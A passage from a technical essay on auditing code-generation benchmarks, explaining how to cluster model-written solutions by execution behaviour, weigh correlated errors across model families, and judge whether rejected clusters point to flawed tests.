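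*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) gets its inputs by *fuzzing* one reference solution, which means running it on many automatically varied inputs to explore its behavior. It then runs all the other solutions on the inputs it has found. This takes little compute, but it may miss inputs that trigger unusual behavior only in another solution.

What to record depends on whether the program is a function or a script. For a function, Jiang and colleagues store the returned value, with decimals rounded to six places. If the function raises an error, they store the error's type without its message, and if it runs for more than five seconds, they store a timeout. For a script, *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* collects the printed output, the error output and the exit code. It also groups solutions by the distance between their records instead of requiring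 the records to be identical. This tolerates trivial differences, but a solution with one wrong result in 50 may be grouped with correct ones.

For step 5, the auditor can give a model two solutions from the same cluster whose code looks different and ask for an input on which their outputs differ. Boundary cases such as empty collections, repeated values, negative numbers and the largest allowed size are worth trying by hand. New inputs can only split clusters, so the auditor can stop at any time and treat the remaining clusters as provisional.

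When running the code is impractical, a model can read pairs of solutions and judge whether they are equivalent. *Functional Entropy* (2026) checked Gemini 2.5 Flash's judgments against test runs. The resulting clusters were more than 93% pure, so the model rarely grouped programs that behaved differently. The check can't show how often the model separated equivalent programs, because two programs that agree on every test may still differ elsewhere.

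### An invented example: the median of a list

Suppose a task says "return the median of a list" and doesn't mention empty lists. One of its two hidden tests checks that the median of 3, 1, 2 is 2, and the other requires `None` for the empty list. The auditor has 12 solutions.

The auditor first tries the lists [3, 1, 2], [9, 4, 4, 1, 6], and [1, 2, 2, 9]. All 12 solutions give the same answers, so there is one cluster. The third list has an even length, but its two middle values are equal, so a solution that picks one of them gets the same result as a solution that averages them. The list [4, 1, 3, 2] separates the two kinds of solution, with ten returning the correct 2.5 and two returning 3.

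The ten correct answers still form one cluster, but the hidden tests accept three of them and reject seven. Programs that behave alike should get the same verdict unless the tests are unreliable, so the auditor knows that the inputs used for clustering are missing one that separates these solutions. The missing input is the empty list.

| Solutions | 3, 1, 2 | 9, 4, 4, 1, 6 | 1, 2, 2, 9 | 4, 1, 3, 2 | Empty list | Hidden tests |
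|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | error | 7 rejected |
| 8–10 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | `None` | 3 accepted |
| 11–12 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | `None` | 2 accepted |

There are now three clusters, and the tests reject 7 solutions and accept 5. If the specification does not define the result for an empty list, ten solutions are correct. The tests reject seven of those ten, so the false-rejection rate is *r* = 7/10. They accept both wrong solutions, so the false-acceptance rate is *a* = 2/2.

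Coarser records would hide some of these differences. *UCoder* (2025) records only which tests each program passes. Doing the same with the two hidden tests would put solutions 8 to 12 in one cluster, mixing the two wrong programs with three correct ones. *CoSPlay* (2026) treats an error as missing evidence rather than as a conflicting output. That makes sense for picking a solution, since the error may come from a bad input, but here it could merge solutions 1 to 10 and hide the difference that explains the seven rejections.

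It helps to group the solutions twice, first using only the inputs whose results the specification settles, and then adding the empty list, which the auditor marked as open. The first grouping gives two clusters, of ten and two solutions. The second gives three, because the cluster of ten splits into the seven rejected solutions and the three accepted correct ones. These seven and three therefore differ only where the specification gives no answer.

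### What the size of a cluster can show

Grouping generated programs by their outputs became well known through AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming competitions. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes how the system generates up to a million programs per problem, half in Python and half in C++. AlphaCode keeps those that pass the example tests in the problem statement, which removes about 99% of them but can still leave tens of thousands. It runs the remaining programs on inputs written by a second model trained for that task, and clusters programs that produce the same outputs. It then submits up to ten programs, one from each cluster, starting with the largest cluster.

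The second model's inputs may break the problem's rules, and the paper notes that even invalid inputs can help to group programs. This is fine for AlphaCode, which groups programs only to avoid submitting the same one twice. An auditor has to be stricter about inputs, because a difference on an invalid input isn't evidence that either program is wrong.

Submitting from the largest cluster first worked best. The paper suggests this is because correct programs tend to behave the same, while programs can be wrong in many ways. With 100,000 programs per problem, clustering raised the share of test problems solved from 27.7% to 29.6%. The gain is modest and comes partly from avoiding duplicate submissions, so it is weak evidence that the largest cluster is usually right.

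Ravuri and Amarasinghe test that idea more directly. Their method, *functional clustering*, has a model write *n* programs and *m* inputs, runs every program on every input, and groups programs with identical outputs. If the largest cluster contains at least a fraction *τ* of the programs, the method returns one of its members. Otherwise it gives no answer. On the competition problems of LiveCodeBench, the method reduced the error rate among returned answers from about 65% to 2% and still solved 37% of the tasks. They chose the threshold using the same tasks, so the result on new tasks would probably be somewhat worse.

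A small pool gives only a rough estimate of a cluster's share. If the models produce a behavior with true probability *C*, the observed share has a standard error of √(*C*(1 − *C*)/*n*). For the largest median cluster, 7 of 12, this is about 14 percentage points, compared with 5 points for the same share of 100 programs. Ravuri and Amarasinghe also give a bound on the chance that a cluster with true share *C* below *τ* reaches the threshold by luck:

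exp(−*n* × *D*), where *D* = *τ* ln(*τ*/*C*) + (1 − *τ*) ln((1 − *τ*)/(1 − *C*)).

For *C* = 0.4 and *τ* = 0.6, the bound is about 0.0003 with 100 programs but 0.38 with 12, which is too high to be reassuring.

The bound accounts for luck in sampling, but a large cluster can still be wrong. On four HumanEval tasks, incorrect programs passed the threshold, and in all four the model had misinterpreted the description. After Ravuri and Amarasinghe added one clarifying sentence to each description, the model produced large clusters of correct programs. A large cluster is therefore good evidence of how models interpret a specification but weaker evidence of its correct meaning.

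The method also assumes that each input has exactly one correct output. Seven of the 219 LiveCodeBench tasks broke this assumption, for example by accepting any ordering of the answer. On such tasks, correct programs split into several clusters, so even the largest cluster may be small when most programs are correct.

To, Nguyen and Bui (2023), in *Functional Overlap Reranking for Neural Code Generation*, deal with scattered clusters by measuring how far they agree. Their method, SRank, defines the *functional overlap* of clusters *i* and *j* as the share of inputs on which they give the same output:

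*I*(*i*, *j*) = (number of inputs with equal outputs) / (number of inputs).

Each cluster's score is the sum of all the cluster sizes, its own included, each multiplied by the overlap with that cluster:

*R*(*i*) = Σ *I*(*i*, *j*) × size(*j*).

SRank can also weight clusters by how many generated tests they pass.

In the median example, solutions 1–7 agree with solutions 8–10 on four of the five inputs and with solutions 11–12 on three. Solutions 8–10 and 11–12 agree on four. The scores are:

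| Solutions | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 7 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 | 10.6 |
| 8–10 | 0.8 × 7 + 3 + 0.8 × 2 | 10.2 |
| 11–12 | 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 3 + 2 | 8.6 |

The cluster of three is a small minority by size, but its overlap score is almost as high as that of the cluster of seven because the two differ on only one input. These scores depend on which inputs are chosen, so adding ten more odd-length lists would push every overlap towards 1 without revealing anything new.

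To and colleagues tested six models and found that scoring clusters by overlap as well as size raised the share of HumanEval problems solved by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points. On a second benchmark, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 2.3. Jiang and colleagues compared three other ways of using execution records and found no significant difference between them in any of 18 experiments, whereas changing the source of the inputs changed accuracy by up to 11 points. An auditor with limited time should therefore improve the inputs before trying more elaborate scoring. Overlap is still useful for finding pairs of clusters that nearly agree, so that somebody can examine the exact inputs on which their outputs differ.

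### Grouping patches to a whole repository

A repository patch usually has no single input and output. It may change several methods in different files, and the effect may appear only in a database query or a rendered page. Tests can take the place of inputs, because a test sets up the objects, calls the code and reports what happened.

Martinez and colleagues built xTestCluster on this idea to group patches that automated repair tools had written for Java programs. For each patch, two test generators, EvoSuite and Randoop, write tests for the files it changes, with a limit of 60 seconds. xTestCluster runs each test several times and discards those whose results vary. It then runs the remaining tests from all patches on every patched version of the program. Patches go in the same cluster if they fail the same tests with the same messages, and patches that pass every test form one cluster.

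A generated test checks for whatever its own patch does, right or wrong, so when another patch fails it, that shows only that the two patches behave differently. The same applies to tests written by language models. In Lu and colleagues' evaluation, the tests that GPT-5.6-sol wrote accepted on average only 50% of the patches that pass the official tests. Such tests are unreliable for grading patches, but they can still show where patches differ.

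Martinez and colleagues applied xTestCluster to 139 bugs with at least two different patches. It found more than one cluster for 68 of them. For each of the other 71, it put all the patches in one cluster, either because they were equivalent or because the generated tests missed the difference.

Earlier studies had already labeled the patches as correct or incorrect, so the clusters can be checked against those labels. Among the bugs with several clusters, 39 had both kinds of patch. The clusters fully separated the two kinds for 15 of these bugs, while at least one cluster mixed them for the other 24. Another 26 bugs had both kinds in their only cluster. The generated tests therefore cleanly separated correct patches from incorrect ones for only 15 of the 65 bugs with both kinds, or 23%. All these patches had passed the projects' own tests, so the remaining differences were probably subtle.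 Even so, an auditor shouldn't assume that patches in the same cluster are equally correct.

More varied tests separate the patches better. EvoSuite and Randoop together separated them cleanly for 15 bugs, compared with 12 for EvoSuite alone and 11 for Randoop alone. But the number of test runs grows quickly as patches are added, because each patch's tests are run on every patch. With 20 tests per patch, 12 patches require 2,880 test runs, and 133 patches require more than 350,000.

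Clustering can also separate patches that are both correct. For the bug Lang-35, xTestCluster put two patches in different clusters, although earlier studies had labeled both correct. One patch adds a condition that throws an exception, and the other replaces two statements and declares that the method may throw an exception.

### How clusters go wrong

A *false split* puts equivalent solutions in different clusters, so agreement looks weaker than it is. A *false merge* puts solutions that behave differently in the same cluster and can hide a wrong one. Most fixes for one error make the other more likely.

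New function names can separate solutions that behave the same. If a test calls a helper that one patch introduced, it fails on every other patch with an import error, and each patch with its own helper ends up in a group by itself. Pylint-4551's hidden tests have the same fault because they import `get_annotation`. The auditor can restrict the tests to names found in the old code or the specification. But if the task asks for a new feature without naming it, those tests never reach the new code, and all the solutions end up in one group. Someone then has to write a small adapter that connects the test to the name each solution uses.

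Side effects can cause both false merges and false splits. If one solution sorts a list in place and another sorts a copy, an auditor who records only the returned list will group them together, although a caller would notice the difference. The auditor should also record the arguments after the call and any files or database rows that the code changed. False splits arise when one run leaves something behind, such as a cache, that affects the next. Lu and colleagues avoid this by resetting to a clean copy of the code before each run.

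Ordering is harder because the right treatment depends on the specification. If any order is acceptable, comparing lists directly separates equivalent solutions. Sorting the lists first prevents this, but it also groups solutions that differ only in order when the order matters. Lu and colleagues describe a task from Caddy, a web server, about an option that lists several network addresses. A test written by GPT-5.6-sol ignored the order of the addresses, while the official tests check it even though the issue doesn't specify it. Sorting the addresses would put accepted and rejected patches in the same cluster.

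Rounding has a similar trade-off. Two correct programs may return 0.3 and 0.30000000000000004 because they add numbers in a different order, and an exact comparison would put them in separate groups. Rounding to six places fixes this example, but it also turns both 0.0000001 and 0.0000002 into zero, which would be a false merge in a task about very small quantities. Comparing printed text can also separate solutions that return equal numbers of different types. In Python, a median solution that averages the middle values of 1, 2, 2, 9 returns `2.0`, while one that picks one of them returns `2`.

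It is better to store each solution's raw output and clean it up only when comparing, so that the auditor can group the solutions with and without the clean-up. For example, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a task to write table-of-contents entries in a format that the prompt specifies down to the spacing. The prompt's example has one space before a vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two. If the auditor collapses repeated spaces, solutions that follow the prompt merge with solutions that match the tests, and the clusters no longer reveal the flaw. It is also better to store error messages in full. Jiang and colleagues drop the messages because they can contain file paths or memory addresses that change from run to run, but without the messages, two different failures of the same type look alike.

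Flaky runs, in which unchanged code gives different results, cause false splits. Timeouts often cause flaky runs, since a busy machine can push a slow solution over the time limit. Lu and colleagues repeat inconsistent runs and count a result as neither a pass nor a failure if it remains unstable. Throwing out every unstable test, as xTestCluster does, is simpler but can cause a false merge when the patch causes the instability. A patch that introduces a race condition, where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first, may make a correct test fail occasionally. To check for this, the auditor can repeat the test on the gold patch and several others. If the result varies with only one patch, that patch is probably the cause, and the variation belongs in its record.

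## When solutions agree with each other and fail the tests

When most of the solutions fall into one cluster and that cluster fails the tests, the solutions may well be right and the tests wrong. The thirteen similar patches that failed django-16667 are an example. If the specification determines what a program should do, all correct programs behave the same way. But a program can be wrong in many ways, so independent mistakes should produce many small clusters.

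The premise that solvers make mistakes independently is weak. They all read the same specification, and a sentence that misleads one may mislead the rest. Language models have also learned from much of the same code and text. Researchers tested the premise on human programmers decades before language models could write code.

### Programmers who made the same mistakes

N-version programming is a way to make critical software more reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run, and the system uses the output most of them give. This works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

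Knight and Leveson gave students at two universities the specification of a simple anti-missile program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students wrote 27 programs without discussing the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a "gold" program, which had already been tested on several million cases.

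The programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. To test whether chance could explain this, Knight and Leveson computed

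*z* = (*K* − *nP*) / √(*nP*(1 − *P*)),

where *K* is the number of inputs on which at least two programs failed, *n* is the number of inputs, and *P* is the probability of such a joint failure if failures are independent. A value above 2.33 would reject independence at the 99% confidence level. The result was 100.51.

A shared teacher doesn't explain the shared faults, since all those that Knight and Leveson analyzed involved programs from both universities. They didn't blame the specification either, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. The faults were subtle errors in mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results in borderline cases when the comparison has limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero but forgot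 180 degrees.

These figures overstate the problem for an audit in one respect. Knight and Leveson counted programs that failed on the same input, while the members of a behavioral cluster must behave alike on every input tried. Programs with the same underlying mistake often behaved differently. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it caused two or more of them to fail on the same input only eight times. Two programs that omitted the 180-degree case failed on 231 and 37 inputs because of it. With enough borderline inputs, clustering would separate these programs from each other as well as from the correct ones.

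Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described their work inaccurately. Forty years later, a repetition of the experiment with AI coding agents reached a similar result.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) asked 23 models, running in five agent systems, to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal from the original specification. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial 200 tests. On 429 of a million further inputs, at least two of these 48 programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

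This time many programs failed in exactly the same way. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. The other 21 form 210 pairs, and in 121 of them both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. That count is possible only if 16 programs all failed on the same inputs and two others shared a different set of failing inputs. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them if they form a long, flat triangle.

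This trap caught different models writing in different languages, and it would produce a large cluster of wrong programs. But the 27 programs that never failed form a larger one. An auditor who looked only at the largest cluster would have seen that it passed and had no reason to doubt the tests. The trap would have misled the auditor only if it had caught most of the pool.

### How often language models are wrong together

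Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured shared failures on 224 programming problems, using twelve models and five programming languages. If program *i* fails *F*ᵢ of *T* tests and program *j* fails *F*ⱼ, independence predicts that they share

*E* = *F*ᵢ*F*ⱼ / *T*

failures. Two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests should share 1.2 failures on average. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than this formula predicts, and on edge cases 72% did. Part of the excess arises because some tests are harder than others, which the formula ignores. Still, an auditor should expect shared mistakes to be most common on edge cases, and hidden tests often check those.

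Models that fail the same test may have given different wrong answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared the answers of 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with more than 12,000 questions. All 37 models were wrong on 160 questions, each of which had nine wrong options. If the models had chosen among these options at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. The actual share was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100% across the questions.

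On one question, all 37 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. Six of these seven questions were flawed, because the official answer was wrong or more than one option was right. Near-unanimity was therefore good evidence of a flaw, but it occurred on only 7 of the 160 questions that every model failed. Bradley doesn't report checking the other 153, so the study doesn't show how quickly this evidence weakens as agreement falls.

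Shared mistakes can make agreement among models much weaker evidence that a test is wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models answered a question wrongly, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong option, often because that option was attractive. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. On a test like this, agreement among failing models is normal and provides little evidence against the answer key. Agreement should be stronger evidence in code, because a program can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice question has options.

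Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, studied agreement in code. They define a model's *incoherence* on a task, *I*, as the probability that two programs it writes for the task give different outputs on a randomly generated input. Its *error*, *E*, is the probability that one of its programs differs from a correct reference on such an input. If two programs disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, so

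*I* ≤ 2*E*.

If each input has only one correct output, disagreement between programs therefore proves that at least one of them is wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that they are correct, because *I* is zero whenever a model makes the same mistake in every program, however large *E* is.

Valentin and colleagues had 16 models write ten programs for each task in HumanEval and MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and ran them on 1,000 inputs per task. Disagreement between programs revealed about two thirds of the tasks on which a model made errors. Where no disagreement appeared, the programs differed from the reference on an average of 19% of inputs in MBPP and 5% in HumanEval. The averages over all tasks were 30% and 11%, so the error rate was roughly a third to a half lower when the programs agreed.

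Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that a task description can be ambiguous or a reference wrong, so some of the remaining errors may come from the benchmarks. But each comparison used programs from only one model, and programs from several models should provide better evidence.

### The unanimous failures in HumanEval+

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) ran that experiment with four models from different families on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. For each of the 164 problems, Liu ran the four programs on the same inputs, about 25 on average. On 147 problems, all four gave identical outputs, and the shared solution passed the tests 95.2% of the time. On the other 17, a solution from the largest cluster passed only 52.9% of the time.

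So on about seven problems, four models from different families agreed on a solution that the tests rejected. An auditor would want to inspect these problems first, but Liu doesn't report inspecting them. The models are probably wrong on some of them, since models misread some HumanEval tasks in the experiments by Ravuri and Amarasinghe and by Sharifloo and colleagues.

Liu inspected six science questions from GPQA on which all four models agreed on an answer that the grader marked wrong. In two cases the models were right and the grader hadn't recognized the format of their answer. Liu attributes the other four to conventions or assumptions that the models shared. In one of those four, the models gave an enthalpy as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the official answer was 11.44 kilojoules per gram, which is the same quantity in different units. If the question didn't ask for a value per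 gram, this is a grading fault too. Liu's sample therefore has two or three faults in six cases, compared with six in seven for Bradley. Both samples are tiny and neither involves code, so they give only a rough idea of what an auditor would find.

Similar-looking code is a poorer guide to correctness than similar behavior. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, had ten models write ten patches each for 525 Java bugs, then picked ten patches per bug. When they picked the patches whose text was most similar to the others, only 25 bugs had at least one patch that passed the tests. The number was 97 when they took one patch from each model, and 164 when they picked patches that differed as much as possible. They call the poor result of picking similar patches the "popularity trap". The comparison is somewhat biased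 against similar patches, since ten nearly identical patches amount to one attempt, but textual similarity still shouldn't count as evidence that a cluster is right.

### Calculating how suspicious a rejected cluster is

Liu also provides a formula for how often a whole group of models will be wrong in the same way. Let *c* be the share of answers that are correct, and *ρ* the correlation between models' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same problems. Let *s* be the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the one wrong answer that also attracts the others. For *M* models,

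*P*(all wrong in the same way) = *s*^*M* × Π ((1 − *c*)*k* + *j*) / (*k* + *j*), where *k* = 1/*ρ* − 1

and the product runs over *j* = 0, 1, ..., *M* − 1. Under the same assumptions, the chance that all *M* are correct is Π (*ck* + *j*) / (*k* + *j*).

Suppose that four models are each correct 70% of the time. If the tests wrongly reject the correct behavior, the auditor will see a unanimous rejected cluster whenever all four models are correct. If the tests are sound, this happens only when all four are wrong in the same way. The ratio of the two chances roughly measures how strongly unanimity points to a flaw:

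| Assumptions | All four correct | All four wrong in the same way | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, *s* = 0.5 | 24% | 0.05% | about 470 |
| *ρ* = 0.47, *s* = 0.5 | 48% | 0.7% | about 70 |
| *ρ* = 0.47, *s* = 0.9 | 48% | 7.5% | about 6 |

The correlation of 0.47 is Liu's average for models from different families, and the measured values of *s* included 0.49 on GPQA and 0.94 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. These values come from mathematics and science questions, so the values for code may differ. But the table shows that shared errors of a realistic size can reduce a ratio of several hundred to a single digit.

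Bayes' rule turns such a ratio into a probability that a task is flawed. The *likelihood ratio* is

*L* = *P*(rejected cluster, if the task is flawed) / *P*(rejected cluster, if the task is sound),

and the rule is

odds after seeing the cluster = odds before × *L*.

Suppose 75 of a benchmark's 500 tasks (15%) are flawed, which is close to the count in SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI found at least 82. Suppose also that a large rejected cluster appears on 40% of the flawed tasks and 4% of the sound ones, so *L* = 10. Then 30 flawed tasks and 17 sound ones have such a cluster, and a task with one has a 64% chance (30/47) of being flawed.

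Now suppose that shared misreadings are more common, and 16% of the sound tasks also have a large rejected cluster, so *L* falls to 2.5. The tasks with such a cluster then include 68 sound ones and the same 30 flawed ones, and the chance that one of them is flawed falls to 30/98, or 31%. That is still twice the 15% chance for a task picked at random, but the auditor has to review 98 tasks instead of 47 to find the 30 flawed ones.

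The answer also depends on how many tasks are flawed to begin with:

| Share of tasks that are flawed | Chance of a flaw if *L* = 10 | Chance of a flaw if *L* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 12% |
| 15% | 64% | 31% |
| 30% | 81% | 52% |

The 40%, 4% and 16% are invented. An auditor can estimate the real rates by counting rejected clusters among tasks that people have already checked. In either version of the example, 45 of the 75 flawed tasks have no large rejected cluster, so a task without one may still be flawed.

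### Weighting solutions by model family

A cluster of ten solutions is less impressive if one model wrote all ten. Liu found an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between different models in the same family, and 0.47 between models from different families. A standard formula converts *n* equally correlated observations into an equivalent number of independent ones:

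*n*′ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Twelve solutions from one model then provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones, and twelve from different families about as much as 1.9. This is a rough guide, because *ρ* measures whether models are wrong on the same problems, not whether they give the same wrong answer. But it suggests that adding more solutions soon provides little further evidence that the common behavior is correct, though it can still reveal rare behaviors.

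Mixing models also helped in Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, which took majority votes among five programs. When the programs came from a single model, voting improved reliability by 24% of what it would have if the programs had failed independently. When they came from at least two models, the figure was 44%.

The simplest correction is to give each family one vote and divide it among the family's solutions. With *F* families, a cluster's weighted share is

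*W* = (1/*F*) × Σ (family's solutions in the cluster / all the family's solutions).

Suppose family A wrote six of the twelve median solutions from the previous section, and families B and C wrote three each. If the seven rejected solutions are all six from A and one from B, their unweighted share is 7/12, or 58%, but their weighted share is (1 + 1/3 + 0)/3, or 44%. The cluster loses its majority under weighting because six of its seven solutions came from the same family.

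The company name is only a rough guide to which models to group together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models agree more often when wrong if they share a developer or an architecture or are similar in size. When Meta's Llama 3.2 90B vision model and the related Llama 3.1 70B text model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. But Bradley found that Llama 3 70B Instruct made errors unlike those of all the other models, including closely related ones. If the auditor has results on enough tasks, it is better to measure how often each pair of models makes the same mistake.

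It's less clear whether stronger models deserve more weight. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that more accurate models agree more when they are wrong. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, but they compared failed tests rather than wrong answers to questions. Faulty answer keys could also explain part of the first result. A strong model makes few real mistakes, so a larger share of its "wrong" answers may be correct answers that the key marks wrong, and correct answers match. When Liu weighted votes by accuracy, the share of correct selections changed by at most 1.1 percentage points, so equal weights are a reasonable default.

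Weighting can't remove a mistake that every family makes. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, 87 of the 121 pairs that failed on exactly the same inputs came from different agent systems.

### Telling the causes apart

In the median example, the seven rejected solutions raise an error on the empty list, where the hidden test requires `None`. Their agreement is weak evidence that an error is the right result, because code that picks the middle element of a sorted list will raise one even if its author never considered empty lists. The test is suspect because the specification doesn't mention the case. If the specification had included "return `None` for an empty list", the test would be right and the seven solutions would have a bug, but the execution records would be the same.

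The records can show where a cluster of agreeing solutions disagrees with the tests, but the auditor needs the specification to decide which is right. The auditor should first confirm that every solution in the cluster fails the same test with the same output. They should then find the input for which that output differs from the test's expected result, run the gold patch on it, and check what the specification requires for that input.

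| Cause | What the specification supports | What the gold patch does |
|---|---|---|
| Overspecified test | Neither result in particular | Differs from the cluster and passes |
| Wrong expected value | The cluster's result | Agrees with the cluster and fails |
| Wrong gold patch | The cluster's result | Differs from the cluster and passes |
| Ambiguous specification | Two or more readings | Follows one of them |
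| Trap | The test's result | Differs from the cluster and passes |

A wrong expected value is the easiest problem to recognize, because the gold patch gives the same output as the agreeing solutions and fails with them. This would happen with the corrupted date test for django-11848. A benchmark that admits only tasks whose gold patch passes shouldn't have this problem unless somebody changed the tests or the environment afterwards.

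A gold patch that alone disagrees with a large cluster of solutions may be wrong, but overspecified tests and traps can produce the same pattern. The patch is more likely to be wrong if its result contradicts a sentence or an example in the specification, or if it does something that no caller would want. Liang and colleagues give the example of a sorting function whose reference solution reorders the original list. Independent solutions would leave that list unchanged, and the only solutions that agree with the reference might be copies of it. The auditor can also check the project's later history, which the models shouldn't see, because the developers may have corrected their own fix after the benchmark's builders copied it.

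None of these signs appears if the solutions share the gold patch's mistake. Knight and Leveson said that all 27 programs and the gold program could contain the same undetected fault, though they thought it very unlikely. The gold patch can also be right when several solutions disagree with it. Knight and Leveson's gold program disagreed with eight of the students' programs on two inputs, and they treated the gold program as correct.

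An ambiguous specification tends to split solutions into several clusters, each based on a defensible reading. Ron and colleagues found that the specification for the anti-missile program doesn't settle which of two equivalent angles to compare with a threshold. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it changes some borderline results when the comparison has limited precision. Some programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro failed because they used one angle and the reference used the other.

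In a trap, the specification is clear but solvers replace the task with a more familiar one, such as checking for balanced brackets instead of nested ones. Sharifloo and colleagues call this "wrong problem mapping". They recorded it 20 times among the 35 LiveCodeBench tasks that all six models failed, and 24 times among the 76 in the hard subset of BigCodeBench. Some of these failures also had other causes, and models that misread a task may still write programs that behave differently. But the counts are high enough that an auditor shouldn't assume that a cluster rejected by the tests is right.

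Drawing on experience reviewing tasks for Terminal-Bench, Bercovich (2026) writes in *Good Benchmarks* that it is "usually fishy" when several agents fail by giving the same wrong answer, though it can be harmless. A common reason is that the task's author built the checks around their own solution, so other valid solutions fail. Bercovich suggests temporarily adding hints to the instructions, such as the name of the method to use. If an agent given these hints passes, the checks are fair to solvers who use that method, but if it still fails, the checks need a closer look.

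Passing with a hint doesn't prove that the original task was fair. On django-16667, models would pass if the instructions told them to return "0-0-0", but the ticket gives them no reason to. The auditor also has to check whether the hint adds information. If models pass after a reminder of something the specification already states, such as that the brackets must be nested and not just balanced, they had probably overlooked it. If they pass only after learning a detail that the specification left out, the specification is ambiguous or the test is overspecified.

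## Judging whether a rejected solution is correct

Someone must judge a failing patch against the specification before it can be used as evidence about the tests, whereas a wrong patch that passes already shows that the tests missed an error. A reviewer can rarely check every permitted input, so a patch is only *plausibly correct* if the reviewer finds no fault in it.

When the tests fail a solution that a reviewer thinks is correct, either the tests or the reviewer is wrong. This evidence can come from a single solution, unlike agreement within a cluster, so an auditor can use it on tasks where the models' solutions fall into many small clusters. But its reliability depends on the reviewer. Because there are hundreds of tasks with dozens of solutions each, the reviewer is usually another language model, called a judge.

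### From a failed test to a verdict

The auditor first narrows the pool to solutions that pass every regression test and fail at least one evaluation test. A patch that fails a regression test has usually broken something that worked before, which is a real fault even if the issue never mentions it. Evaluation tests are more likely to be overspecified because they check the developers' own fix. If most solutions in the original pool fail the same regression test, though, the auditor should examine that test separately.

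The judge then gets the specification, the patch, the code around it, and the failing assertion, with the value the test expects and the value the patch produced. The aim is to find out whether the failure is the model's fault or the task's. It helps to split this into two questions:

1. Does the specification, or a clear convention in the existing code, require the value that the test expects?
2. Does the patch do everything that the specification requires?

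| | The patch meets the specification | The patch doesn't meet it |
|---|---|---|
| The expected value is required | The judge has contradicted itself | The model is at fault |
| The expected value isn't required | The tests rejected a correct solution | The test is suspect, but the patch is wrong too |

On django-16667, neither the ticket nor the widget's convention calls for "0-0-0", so the answer to the first question is no. That makes the test suspect even if a particular patch has an unrelated bug. The first question is also easier to answer than the second, because it concerns one value rather than a patch's whole behavior.

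### The failure audit of SWE-Bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) applied a procedure like this to a whole benchmark. The public part of SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks from 11 repositories, with extra requirements written by people for each issue. Dan and colleagues ran four agent configurations on every task: Claude Opus 5 in the agent program Claude Code, GPT-5.6 in Codex, and both models in a simpler program, mini-swe-agent. A judge read the record of each run, the patch, the test log and the tests, and attributed each failure to the model or the task. The audit flagged a task when the tests had rejected a patch that followed a reasonable reading of the instructions.

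One flagged task comes from vuls, a vulnerability scanner. The instructions are to fall back to the name of an application's directory, and two of the four configurations did so and reported `Sample.app`. The test requires `Sample` because the gold patch removes the suffix, a step missing from the instructions.

The failure audit flagged 54 tasks. In a separate audit, a model compared the instructions with the tests and the gold patch without running anything, and a person reviewed its findings. That audit flagged 161 tasks but missed 39 of the 54 found by the failure audit. Dan and colleagues later repaired or discarded most of the 200 tasks flagged in the two audits.

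The 54 tasks are not an estimate of how many flawed tests the benchmark originally had. Dan and colleagues had already revised hundreds of tasks by then. A failure audit also can find a flaw only if at least one configuration fails because of it, so it misses any unstated detail that all four configurations match, by luck or from memory.

### Datacurve's comparison of two benchmarks

Dan and colleagues used a judge to find suspicious tasks. Datacurve, the company that makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, used one to estimate how often the tests are wrong. According to the research organization Epoch AI, DeepSWE has 113 original tasks from 91 open-source repositories, and its hand-written tests check observable behavior rather than a specific implementation.

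VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on each task, for a total of 900 runs per benchmark. A judge then independently assessed whether each patch solved the problem.
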